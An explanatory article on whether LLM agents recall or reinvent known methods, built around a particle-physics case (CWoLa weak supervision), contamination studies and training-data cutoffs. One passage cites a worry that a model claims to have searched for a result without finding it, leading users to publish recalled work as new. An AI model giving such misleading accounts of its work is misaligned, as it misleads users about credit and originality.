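# Do LLM agents rediscover known methods, or recall them? Evidence from cases, and what training-data cutoffs can show

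## What rediscovery, recall and reinvention mean

In AI research, rediscovery means that an AI system produces a method or result that people already know and that the task did not supply. Researchers use such cases to judge whether AI systems can do science, because they can check the output against a known answer, which an open problem lacks. Most of these systems are agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that work in steps and use tools, for instance by running code and reading the output. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its training data includes a large part of the published literature, so an agent that arrives at a known method may be recalling it from training.

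A case from particle physics shows why recall and rediscovery are hard to tell apart. *Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2025) gave agents simulated collision data and asked whether the data contained a new particle. The prompt hinted that machine learning seemed necessary but left the method open. In 12 of 16 runs, the agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 turned to Classification Without Labels (CWoLa), by name. Physicists had already used CWoLa for years. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021), the report on the public challenge from which the data come, describes a team applying it there. GPT-5's training data run to September 2024, and *Agents of Discovery* notes that all four models tested could in principle have been familiar with the method. The runs therefore don't show whether GPT-5 remembered CWoLa or whether the data would have led a model to it anyway.

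Rediscovery means that an agent's output matches a known method or result, whether or not it appeared in the model's training text. Zeytuncu (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Rediscover a Blaschke-Curve Invariant?*, uses the word in the same operational sense, for an agent that produced and tested a relation missing from its instructions. Recall is rediscovery that depends on the method or result having appeared in the training text. Reinvention is rediscovery when the training text contained only the knowledge on which the method or result builds. Neither term covers a model that was trained on a description of a method but could have produced the method without it.

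A withheld result is a finding that the experimenters know but leave out of the prompt. It may still be in the training data, because experimenters usually control only what the agent reads during the test. Contamination means that a test's answer, or text that gives it away, is in the training data or in what the agent can read while it works. The developers of many models state a knowledge cutoff, and the training data contain little or nothing from after that date. A post-cutoff match is agreement between an agent's output and work first made public after the cutoff.

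### How text becomes knowledge in the weights

An LLM stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, rather than in a library of documents. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, an algorithm feeds the model text in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch to make that text a little more probable. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied this process by adding passages about invented subjects, such as a fortieth government of Mars, to the training text of partly trained versions of the open model OLMo. It measured the probability that the model assigned to key phrases, which jumped after each encounter and fell again while the model trained on other text. According to the paper, a model acquires a fact by accumulating these small gains faster than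 it loses them.

They tested the model on the exact sentence, a paraphrase of it, and facts that follow only from several sentences together. It improved most on the exact sentence and least on the combined facts. But when the passages were worded differently each time the model saw them, the gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, models could recall a fact after fine-tuning only if they had seen it in several templates during pretraining. A well-known method is close to the ideal case for this kind of recall, because many people have described it in papers, lecture notes and code. A model can reproduce it in sentences that match no single source.

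Contamination of this kind is hard to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are texts that use different words to pose the same task as a test item or to supply the insight that solves it. They searched all of the later training data but only 1% of the pretraining text, and still found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. The best single filter they tried removed 6.5% of the duplicates.

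Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so it can't be searched. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that the same lemma produced by an LLM is evidence of either reasoning or uncredited copying, depending on whether the training data contain a near-duplicate, possibly in another formulation or language. He concludes that nobody can determine which it is when the data are closed.

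### Routes to a match

An agent's output can match a published method in at least five ways. The plainest is recall of the method by name. A coined name such as CWoLa is strong evidence of exposure, because an agent could not derive the acronym from collision data. Exact wording is also strong evidence. *RECAP* (2025), a study of copyrighted books in LLMs, found that verbatim extraction was highly unlikely to succeed with models that had not trained on the book. But the name shows only that the model had been exposed to the method. The agent may have chosen the procedure for other reasons and then applied the familiar name.

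Observers mistake named recall for invention when they check only whether the prompt contained the method. Zeytuncu warns that a theorem withheld from the prompt may still have been in the pretraining data. According to Mossel, the mistake then spreads when the model reports that it searched for the result and could not find it, and the user declares the result new.

A model can also recall a method without naming it. In the physics experiment, the agent built on GPT-4.1 did not mention CWoLa, yet in 11 of 16 runs it used weak supervision, which means training a classifier without a correct label for each example, for instance on two mixtures with different shares of signal. The agents had received one file of mixed data and one of pure background, a common layout for this technique. Such a layout can act as a retrieval cue, which is a word, name or arrangement of data in the task that prompts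 the model to recall a memorised method. A name can be a cue even when the model writes it itself. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, blocked models from writing an algorithm's name while they worked on a programming task that called for that algorithm. Recovery rates fell by 19–39%, although the models' weights had not changed.

A model can combine known parts into a method without remembering the method as a whole. Abram Demski, in a forum post asking for examples of new insights from LLMs, passed on a second-hand story about a chemist whose synthesis kept failing at one step. An LLM proposed a cause and a modified setup, which worked. The chemist then searched for the idea and could not find it anywhere, even knowing the details. Demski tentatively suggests that the model had pieced together a causal picture from loosely related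 chemistry. He also points to an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, after which the model could state that the city was Paris. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers chose the fine-tuning data, whereas a failed web search is a poor test of what a training set contains.

Most people probably use "invention" to mean deriving a method from the problem it solves. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, suggests the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm as a test case. The algorithm finds a word in a long text without stepping back in the text. A model that did not know the algorithm could start from the obvious method, which moves the word along by one letter after each mismatch and begins comparing again. To speed this up, the model could observe that the letters matched so far are already known, and conclude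 that a small table, computed from the word alone, gives how far to move the word after each mismatch.

Some tasks leave only one sensible choice. Zeytuncu's agent received the coordinates of lines generated from a Blaschke product, a type of complex function, and found a cubic equation that the lines satisfy. The equation predicted 480 further lines to within rounding error. Zeytuncu later ran a routine that fits polynomials of increasing degree and picks the first with a unique solution. It found the same cubic, as will anyone who tries low-degree polynomials on these coordinates. Similarly, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found that models can guess a significant share of the passages they reproduce word for word, because the continuation largely follows from the opening.

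An answer forced by the data and their representation looks like reinvention because the model can reach it without remembering the method. If the model had never encountered the method, the answer even fits the definition. But the person who chose the data and their representation had already done most of the work of finding the method.

The routes also have no sharp boundaries between them. If a model has never seen a theorem but knows two lemmas that imply it in one line, few people would call deriving it much of a reinvention. Yang tries to set the boundary with a "forget-closure", which contains the target result, its paraphrases, the lemmas that entail it and the chains of reasoning that lead to it indirectly. His test would apply unlearning (further training meant to remove one piece of knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities) to the whole closure, then ask the model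 to derive the result from permitted axioms. But those axioms must also entail the result for a derivation to be possible, so someone has to decide how many steps from the result the closure ends. Human researchers also work from what they have read, and the originality of their results depends on how far they went beyond it.

### The odds that a model had seen the method

Closed training data rule out proof, as Mossel argues, but they still allow an estimate. After a match, the odds that the method was in the training data are the prior odds multiplied by how much likelier a match is for a model that has seen the method:

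$$\frac{P(\text{seen}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{not seen}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{seen})}{P(\text{not seen})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{seen})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{not seen})}$$

An LLM agent has probably already been exposed to any idea that people have discussed at length. *EULER* (2026), a study of multi-agent mathematics, gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture. Because people have discussed it publicly for decades, an agent's success alone would not show whether it found the ideas through fresh search or had seen them before.

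In this invented example, the prior odds that the model had seen the method are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. On an easy or strongly hinted task, the model matches the method 95% of the time if it has seen it and 90% of the time if it has not. The ratio of these rates is 1.06, so a match moves the odds to about 4.2 to 1 and the probability to 81%. The experimenter learns almost nothing from the match about where the method came from. On a hard task without hints, the rates are 60% and 1%. The ratio is then 60, so a match moves the odds to 240 to 1 and the probability of exposure to above 99%.

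A match on a hard task would be the most impressive reinvention, but it is also the strongest sign of exposure. A claim of reinvention on such a task therefore needs very good separate evidence that the model had not been exposed to the method. Even if that evidence puts the prior odds of exposure at 1 to 1,000, a match that is 60 times more likely with exposure than without it raises the probability of exposure to about 6%.

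The prior probability that the model had seen CWoLa is close to 1, so it is more useful to ask whether the match depended on that exposure. If we assume that reading about a method never stops a model from finding it, the share of matches that would have happened without exposure is P(match | not seen) divided by P(match | seen). In the invented example, this share is about 95% on the easy task and under 2% on the hard one.

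P(match | not seen) is the difficult number to obtain. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues measured its equivalent for ordinary text. For each of three collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, then compared accuracy on each document between models that had trained on it and models that had not. Both groups scored high on some documents, which the paper calls simple. The hardest documents also showed little difference, because even the models trained on them had failed to learn them. Retraining a leading model hundreds of times is impractical, so researchers use substitutes. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, included passages that cannot exist in any training corpus, so a model has no scholarly commentary on them to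 remember. It also included passages in McCarthy's style without any allusion, to catch models that report an allusion based on style alone.

Unlearning is another substitute, but Zhao and colleagues found that hints can greatly change the recovery rate. After unlearning, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered the target algorithms in an average of 30.1% of trials without hints and 72.5% with step-by-step hints. For the Moore voting algorithm, the rate rose from 0 to 100%. Unlearning can leave traces of the old knowledge, so these rates may be higher than those of a model that had never seen the algorithms.

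The number of guesses matters too. A commenter on Demski's post discussed a system that had given scientists five hypotheses, one of which agreed with what they already believed. The commenter objected that with enough hypotheses, one is likely to sound like the answer. If five independent guesses each have a 10% chance of matching (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one match is 41%. Another commenter replied that guessing rarely works on problems that are hard to solve and easy to verify. That seems right when the answer must be precise, since five guesses with a 0.1% chance each have only a 0.5% chance of including it. The reply is less convincing when the experimenters judge a match by resemblance.

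### Why the origin matters

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether an agent recalls a method or finds it independently. The chemist needed a synthesis that worked. Diefenbacher and colleagues see value in agents that take over routine analyses and calibrations in large experiments, where the methods are known but applying them takes a lot of labour. Success by recall is also decent evidence that an agent will cope with other problems that have published solutions. But it leaves open who deserves credit. Mossel's main worry is that a scientist may publish an agent's output as new without knowing whose work it repeats.

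A model's recall of known solutions is poor evidence of how it will perform on problems that nobody has solved. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Across their experiments, scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise as well, though the comparison for MuSR is weak because the model scored near chance on the related benchmark to begin with. Exposure to some benchmark items can therefore raise scores on questions the model has never seen, as long as they belong to the same narrow family.

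Reinvention bears more directly on whether agents can find what nobody has found, which is why Yang wants to test for it. But in such a test, the experimenters already know that a solution exists. A commenter in Demski's thread suspected that teams reporting striking results had chosen problems they already had satisfying answers to, and had given the system clues. With an open problem, nobody can be sure in advance that a solution exists or know which clues to give the agent.

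## Weak supervision at the LHC Olympics

GPT-5 arrived at CWoLa using data from the LHC Olympics, a public challenge to find new particles hidden in simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The human teams developed their methods on a practice dataset, with each event labelled as signal or background, and then applied them to unlabelled "black boxes". Diefenbacher and colleagues removed the labels from the practice dataset and gave it to their agents as if it were a black box. Because the agents couldn't first test a method on labelled data, the experimenters compensated by keeping only the mass range that contained the signal.

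### The data and the four agents

Every event in the dataset has two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. In background events, the jets come from ordinary quarks and gluons. In signal events, a heavy particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV decays into two lighter new particles, each of which produces a jet. The agents received five numbers per event: the combined mass of the two jets, the mass of the lighter jet, the difference between the two jet masses, and, for each jet, a measure of how clearly it splits into two prongs.

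The first file mixed 121,352 background events with 772 signal events, so the signal made up 0.63% of it. The second file held 122,124 events, and the prompt guaranteed that all of them were background.

Diefenbacher and colleagues divided the work among four agents, each an instance of the same LLM with its own role and memory. The researcher planned the analysis, requested programs, ran them, looked at the plots and wrote the report. The coder wrote the programs in Python. A code reviewer checked each program against the request, and a logic reviewer checked the researcher's conclusions against the output files. The agents never saw the events, only what their programs printed or plotted. For machine learning they had only scikit-learn, a Python library of mostly classical methods such as decision trees. None of their tools searched the web, so their knowledge of particle physics came from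 the model's weights or the prompt.

The experimenters ran each combination of model and prompt 16 times. To compare models, they used the prompt with the hint about machine learning.

### Why two mixtures are enough

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to tell two kinds of event apart. Physicists usually train classifiers on simulated events because real collisions come without labels, but the classifier may also learn the simulation's errors. In *Classification without labels*, Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) proposed training on real data instead. Their method needs two samples that contain different proportions of signal. The classifier learns to tell which sample an event comes from, and the physicist then uses it, unchanged, to tell signal from background.

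This works even though the classifier is trained without being told which events are signal. The proof starts from the best possible classifier. Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the probabilities of observing features $x$ in a signal event and in a background event. Their ratio, $L = p_S/p_B$, is how many times more likely the features are in a signal event than in a background event. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking events by $L$ keeps at least as much signal as any other ranking for the same amount of background.

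Now take two samples with signal fractions $f_1 > f_2$. The probability of observing $x$ in each is

$$p_1 = f_1\,p_S + (1-f_1)\,p_B, \qquad p_2 = f_2\,p_S + (1-f_2)\,p_B.$$

The best classifier for telling the samples apart ranks events by $p_1/p_2$. Dividing the top and bottom of this ratio by $p_B$ gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{f_1 L + 1 - f_1}{f_2 L + 1 - f_2}.$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $L$ is $(f_1-f_2)/(f_2L+1-f_2)^2$, which is positive whenever $f_1 > f_2$. The mixture ratio therefore rises with $L$, so both ratios rank events in the same order. Training the classifier doesn't require knowing $f_1$ or $f_2$.

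In the agents' data, $f_1 = 0.0063$ and $f_2 = 0$, so the ratio is $0.0063L + 0.9937$. An event that is 100 times more typical of signal than of background has $L = 100$ and a mixture ratio of 1.62, while an event that could not be signal has $L = 0$ and a mixture ratio of 0.994. The mixture ratio ranks events in the same order as $L$, but over a much narrower range. The small difference is still useful, because about 39% of the events with $L = 100$ in the mixed file are signal, compared with 0.63% of the whole file.

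The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner. Metodiev and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem with two bell curves and found that it matched training with full labels only when the samples were large and their signal fractions were far enough apart. The signal fractions in the agents' two files differed by less than one percentage point. The method also requires the background to look the same in both samples, or the classifier will learn to detect the difference in background.

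The 2017 paper used the method to separate quark jets from gluon jets. It warned that the method might not apply to searches for new particles, where one of the two classes may not exist in the data. Physicists later adapted it to such searches. *Boosting mono-jet searches with model-agnostic machine learning* (2022) describes a version in which the two samples are a signal region, where a new particle should show up, and a control region, where it should be rarer. If there is no new particle, the two regions contain the same kind of events and the classifier can do no better than guess.

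Metodiev and colleagues say in a footnote that they learned of a mathematically equivalent result only after they had developed their framework. That result came from work on noisy labels, where random errors have flipped some of the labels in a training set. People who know how ordinary classifiers work can thus reach CWoLa without having read about it, and perhaps a model can too. But the three physicists already knew earlier work on weak supervision, and they presumably spent much longer on the problem than an agent does in one run.

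### From finding events to estimating the background

A physicist who has picked out unusual events still needs to know how many such events the background alone would produce. Nachman (2020), in *Anomaly Detection for Physics Analysis and Less than Supervised Learning*, calls the selection of anomalous events irrelevant without this number. A classifier can also help estimate it.

Suppose that a classifier learns to tell sample A from sample B, with equal total weight on each, and outputs a number $s$ between 0 and 1. With the usual training objectives and enough data, $s$ approaches the probability that an event with these features comes from A:

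$$s = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

If the physicist gives every event in B the weight $s/(1-s)$, the weighted sample has the same distribution as A. For example, A could be real data from a control region with almost no signal, and B could be simulated background for the same region. Where the classifier outputs 0.75, real events are three times as common as simulated ones, so each simulated event gets a weight of 3. The physicist then applies the same weighting to simulated events in the signal region to correct the predicted background there. This works only if the simulation makes the same errors in both regions.

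CWoLa uses the same ratio only to rank events, but background estimation needs its actual value. If the classifier outputs 0.8 instead of 0.75, the ranking may not change, but the weight rises from 3 to 4 and the predicted background is a third too high. So an agent that can use a classifier to find unusual events may not know how to use one to estimate a background.

Physicists have simpler methods that follow the same logic. In the control-region method, as Nachman describes it, they correct the simulation with real events from a selection close to the signal region. The ABCD method uses two independent variables and divides the events into four regions by whether each variable is high or low. If, for example, 6,000 events are low in both variables, 300 are high only in the first and 200 are high only in the second, the expected background with both high is 300 × 200 / 6,000 = 10 events.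 The factor of 200/6,000 scales the count in one region to predict the count in another, as the classifier weights do, except that it is the same for every event. The sideband method fits a smooth curve to the background on both sides of a possible new particle's mass and uses it to estimate the background in between. Nachman mentions proposals to do this step with machine learning, and cites studies that used classifier outputs to estimate a likelihood ratio. In 2020, the new anomaly-detection methods he reviewed were only starting to be used on experimental data.

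The sideband method fails if the event selection creates a peak in the background. This effect, called mass sculpting, can happen when a classifier trains on the combined mass, because it may then favour background events near one mass. The simplest precaution is to leave mass-sensitive features out of the training, although a powerful classifier can still infer the mass from other features.

The experimenters gave the agents in the LHC Olympics experiment a background, so the agents did not have to estimate one. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe their setup as deliberately simplified for this reason.

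### What the four models did

After each run, Diefenbacher and colleagues used the hidden labels to calculate the significance improvement characteristic (SIC), which measures how well the agent's scores separated signal from background. The SIC is the share of signal events that pass a cut on the score, divided by the square root of the share of background events that pass. A cut that keeps 30% of the signal and 0.5% of the background has a SIC of about 4.2. Keeping every event gives a SIC of 1, so a maximum close to 1 means the scores were nearly useless. The table shows the results for the prompt with the machine-learning hint. A bump hunt is a search for a local excess of events at one mass.

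| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated end of training data | October 2023 | June 2024 | June 2024 | September 2024 |
| Successful runs out of 16 | 4 or 5 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Runs with weak supervision | 1 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Runs that named CWoLa | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Runs with a bump hunt | 0 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Runs that left the combined mass out of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
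| Average maximum SIC | 1.28 | 1.78 | 3.36 | 4.46 |

The paper reports five successful GPT-4o runs in the text but four in the table of methods. Five is probably right, because the table counts four unsupervised analyses and one weakly supervised one. These two categories also add up to the number of runs for GPT-4.1, and for o4-mini once its one run without machine learning is included. But four could be right if one GPT-4o run combined both methods. Either way, there are too few successful runs to be certain of much about GPT-4o's choice of method.

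Before any selection, the signal is 772/√121,352, or about 2.2 times the typical random fluctuation of the background. GPT-5's average SIC of 4.46 would raise this to about 9.9, and GPT-4o's 1.28 to only 2.8. In practice an agent would gain less, because finding the best cut requires the hidden labels. A few very good runs, with maximum SICs of around 10 and 15, pulled up the averages for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Apart from these runs, the paper reports that the two models performed mostly similarly.

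GPT-4.1 used weak supervision in 11 runs and GPT-5 in 15, a difference that could easily be chance. If both models had the same underlying tendency to use it, Fisher's exact test gives a 17% probability of a gap at least this large. But GPT-4.1 never named CWoLa and GPT-5 named it in 12 runs, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

### What the name shows

The stated cutoffs can't exclude recall for any of the four models, even if they are accurate. The earliest is October 2023, six years after the paper that introduced CWoLa, and by then the training data could have included the method in many forms. For example, Nachman's review covers it, and *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) presents the argument about mixtures as a shortcut to the best classifier.

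GPT-5's use of the name therefore points to recall, though it did more than repeat the standard method. In searches for new particles, CWoLa normally uses data from outside the signal region to stand in for the background. GPT-5 recognised that it could skip this step because it already had a background sample. Specialists call weak supervision with a perfect background sample an "idealized anomaly detector", a term GPT-5 never used. Most likely, GPT-5 recalled the better-known method and adapted it to the files it had.

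The 11 runs in which GPT-4.1 used weak supervision without naming CWoLa are harder to interpret. The model may have recalled the method without its name, or it may have done the obvious thing with the two files. GPT-5 also used about three times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run as GPT-4.1, so it had more opportunities to mention CWoLa. GPT-4.1's failure to name CWoLa is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't know the method.

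*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney et al., 2026) cites these runs as showing that agents can "independently arrive at sensible analysis strategies" without explicit instructions. Nobody told the agents to use CWoLa, but their strategy could still have come from the models' training data.

### The files as a retrieval cue

An agent that has one file of mixed events, one file of pure background and a library of classifiers will probably think of training a classifier to tell the files apart, which is already weak supervision. The two files can remind a model of the method if it knows the literature, but they can also suggest the procedure to a model that doesn't. We would therefore expect an agent to train on one file against the other whether it recalled the method or reinvented it.

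A model that had read about the LHC Olympics could have recognised it from any of several other cues in the prompt. The column names identify jet masses and the measure of how a jet splits. The required outputs are a p-value, a description of the new physics and the number of signal events, worded almost as they were in the challenge. The general instructions to the researcher agent also include "max SIC", an abbreviation that physicists use in anomaly detection.

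If a model recognised the dataset, it could also have recalled the answer, since the organisers had published the practice dataset with its labels. The masses reported in the main setup are a poor test of this, because the agents received only events between 3.3 and 3.7 TeV, a range centred on the true mass of 3.5 TeV. A side experiment with GPT-4.1 is more informative because it used data from the full mass range. In one version, the prompt said that a new particle existed and asked for its mass. The answers varied widely, and many were far from 3.5 TeV. GPT-4.1 evidently either did not recall the mass or did not connect it with the data. It could still have recalled the method, because a model can know a popular technique without remembering the details of one dataset.

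Every prompt included the background file, so the experiment doesn't show how much the file contributed. The experimenters could easily test this by giving one group of agents only the mixed file, and another group both files with the physics disguised, for example as sensor readings from two factories. If agents in the second group still trained a classifier to tell the two files apart, the arrangement of the data would be enough to suggest the procedure. If they didn't, the vocabulary of particle physics had probably been prompting recall. Zhao and colleagues found that a name can act as a cue in programming tasks, and the same may be true of a column heading.

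### Knowledge or skill

GPT-5 may have done better than the older models because it knew more particle physics, or because it was better at using what all of them knew. The cutoffs don't settle this. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini have the same stated cutoff, yet GPT-4.1 used weak supervision in 11 of 16 runs and o4-mini in 5 of 14. The direct test would be to ask each model, outside the task, what CWoLa is and when it works. Diefenbacher and colleagues did not do this, but some of their other experiments help distinguish the two explanations.

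They varied the prompt for GPT-4.1, which changes what an agent does without changing the model's knowledge. One version gave no hint about machine learning and asked the agent to propose five ideas and pursue the most promising and unique one. With the same files, the agent used an unsupervised method in most runs, usually the isolation forest, which looks for events that are easy to separate from the rest. With the hint alone, it used weak supervision in 11 of 16 runs. When it could also ask for feedback on its scores, it did so in 8 of 16. When the prompt also set a target SIC of 20, only 1 of 11 successful runs used weak supervision. How often a model uses a method is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge of that method. These results also show that the two files did not determine the choice, at least for GPT-4.1.

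GPT-4.1 often used weak supervision, but with little success. It applied the technique in 11 runs but reported a signal in only four runs altogether. In one of those four, the program mistakenly included the file labels among the training features, so the classifier separated the files perfectly and the agent estimated that nearly all the events were signal. The researcher agent noticed that the result was implausible but misidentified the cause, and the next attempt repeated the mistake.

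The full mass range gives the clearest example of an agent using a method without understanding it. One GPT-4.1 agent trained an ordinary classifier, saw that most of the scores were close to 0.5, and concluded that there was no new physics. Yet its scores had a maximum SIC of about 30, by far the highest in that comparison. Luck may have contributed to such an extreme value, which can depend on a handful of background events. The derivation of CWoLa explains why the scores should have been close to 0.5. The mixed file contained 500 signal events among 500,000, so $f_1 = 0.001$. For an event with $L = 100$, the mixture ratio is 1.10 and the ideal score is 0.52. Even with $L = 1{,}000$, the score reaches only 0.67. An agent that had worked out the method from first principles would have known to look at the few highest scores. This agent used the right procedure but misread its output, as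 one would expect if it had learned the procedure as a routine.

GPT-5 was the only model to leave the combined mass out of training, which it did in 8 of its 16 runs. It may have recalled from the literature that this prevents mass sculpting, or it may have inferred that a classifier trained on the mass would spoil the bump hunt. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is unfair because the precaution matters mainly when a bump hunt follows, and GPT-5 carried one out in every run while GPT-4.1 did so in only two. o4-mini, which carried out ten bump hunts and never excluded the mass, is a somewhat better comparison, but it often searched for bumps without first training a classifier.

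GPT-5 was also the better programmer. It wrote about four times as much code as the other models, and its code produced the fewest errors. Even so, it reported a signal in only 9 of its 16 runs. The evidence suggests that skill explains a good part of the difference in results. GPT-4.1 already had a workable form of weak supervision, whatever its source, and often failed at the later steps. The experiment can't show how much GPT-5's wider knowledge added, since the runs in which it named CWoLa also benefited from its better programming.

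The models' choice of classifier can be read in the same two ways. GPT-5 used boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision trees, in most of its runs, while the human teams at the LHC Olympics had also used several kinds of neural network. Diefenbacher and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of deep-learning libraries, but they can't rule out that the models knew of research recommending boosted trees for tabular data.

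### Agents on real collision data

Moreno and colleagues gave agents a task closer to a physicist's work: analyzing recorded data from CMS, one of the large LHC detectors, and from ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors at an earlier collider at the same laboratory. Their framework runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. The agents choose the events, estimate the backgrounds, calculate the uncertainties and write the report. A human steps in once, to approve the analysis before the agents look at all the data in the signal region.

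In the CMS analysis, the agents measured how often the Higgs boson decays into two tau leptons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. They looked for events in which one tau had produced a muon and the other a narrow jet. Several other processes imitate this pattern, and the agents estimated three of them from control regions:

- A W boson can produce a real muon while an unrelated jet passes for a tau. The agents measured this background among events with a high transverse mass, a quantity calculated from the muon and the missing momentum, and extrapolated it to the signal region.
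- Collisions that produce many jets can imitate both particles. The agents counted pairs in which the muon and the tau candidate had the same electric charge, which a Higgs boson cannot produce, and multiplied the count by a factor measured in data.
- Top quarks usually leave a jet from a bottom quark. The agents selected events with such a jet and used them to set the size of the top-quark background.

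All three are standard methods. The agents also trained a classifier, but used it to separate the Higgs signal from the background. The report on the analysis mentions no classifier weights in the background estimates.

The agents did not make the first of these choices themselves, because normalising the W background with events at high transverse mass was specified in the prompt. The prompt did not specify the other two methods, but it described the analysis as loosely following two CMS publications, which it cited. An agent could have taken the methods from those papers if it could open them, or from memory if it had seen the papers in training.

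The top-quark estimate is another case in which the agents had a method but did not use it properly. They had measured the background in its control region, but they left the measurement out of their first fit to the data and assumed an uncertainty of 35% instead. That fit gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20, where 1 is the prediction of the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics. The agents found the problem themselves, and including the measurement changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13. This agrees with the 1.01 ± 0.41 that CMS had published for the same channel, but the agents' uncertainty is too large for the agreement to be much of a test.

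The ALEPH agents could search a database built from papers, theses and conference proceedings, with 575 ALEPH documents available as readable text. The CMS and DELPHI agents did not have this database, but they may not have worked from memory alone, because Moreno and colleagues mention optional internet access and the framework requires every analysis to begin with a survey of two or three published ones. Moreno and colleagues consider memory a "brittle foundation" for such work, since training data rarely preserve the details of a particular experiment's event selection.

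In every case, the agents' strategy resembled that of a published analysis. Moreno and colleagues expected and wanted this, because the agents consulted the literature and mostly repeated known measurements. They also warn that agents are unlikely to use techniques that are not widespread, even where these would be appropriate. For example, one prompt suggested correcting a measurement for detector distortions with either an established iterative method or OmniFold, a newer method that uses classifier weights. They list the iterative method and a simpler correction among the agents' choices for measurements of this kind, but not OmniFold.

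One of the ALEPH results was probably new. The agents measured the Lund jet plane density, a map of how quarks radiate as they turn into jets, which to the authors' knowledge nobody had measured in electron-positron collisions. If nobody had published the numbers, the agents couldn't have recalled them. But the prompt specified the algorithm and the coordinates, and the agents reported using an earlier analysis of the same data as the template for their corrections. A new result can therefore come entirely from known methods, so it isn't evidence that an agent can invent a method.

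The DELPHI runs covered several of the ALEPH measurements without the database, but they do not show how much the agents depended on it. They used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so any difference from the ALEPH runs could come from the model or from the missing papers. Moreno and colleagues also do not present the numerical results of the DELPHI runs.

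## What a knowledge cutoff date does and does not show

The stated cutoffs of the LHC models could not exclude recall, because all of them fell years after the paper that introduced CWoLa. If a method first became public after a model's cutoff, recall should be impossible, because the model can't have learned the method from text that didn't exist yet. A cutoff after the method became public doesn't establish that the model learned it, since the method may be missing from the training data or appear there too rarely for the model to retain it.

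The strength of that evidence depends on when the model stopped taking in new text and when the method first became public, and both dates are harder to establish than they seem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers state a cutoff to warn users that later information may be missing, not to guarantee that the model contains none. The paper is about models that predict real-world events, where testers face much the same problem, because a model isn't forecasting if its training data included the outcome.

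### Stated and effective cutoffs

Forecasting also provides good recent evidence that stated cutoffs are informative. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a constant 50% scores 0.25.

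GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its stated cutoff of September 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's error jumped by about 0.17 at January 2025, which the paper treats as its cutoff (elsewhere it gives December 2024). On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both. The later questions weren't much harder, since human forecasters had an error of 0.232 on questions from before all the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on questions from after them.

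These are quarterly averages, so they show when a model's knowledge ends only to within a few months. They also concern events that newspapers covered widely. A model may know much less about a technical paper published just months before its cutoff, because few people had cited or discussed it by then.

A model can also have different cutoffs for different sources. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Dated Data* for an earlier generation of open models. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the text. They took the month whose versions a model predicted best as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the effective cutoff matched that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia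 copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019.

Cheng and colleagues traced the lag to old text in new web crawls. A recent crawl still contains many years-old copies of pages, and duplicate filters miss copies with small differences. A model is therefore less likely to recall a recent method than its stated cutoff suggests, but the old text doesn't give it any knowledge of later work.

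They also found that RefinedWeb, a dataset made from web pages, contains Wikipedia text copied by other sites, even though its developers excluded wikipedia.org. Keeping a method out of a training set may be similarly difficult, because removing a journal's website would presumably leave descriptions of its papers elsewhere in the data.

### Text that reaches a model after its cutoff

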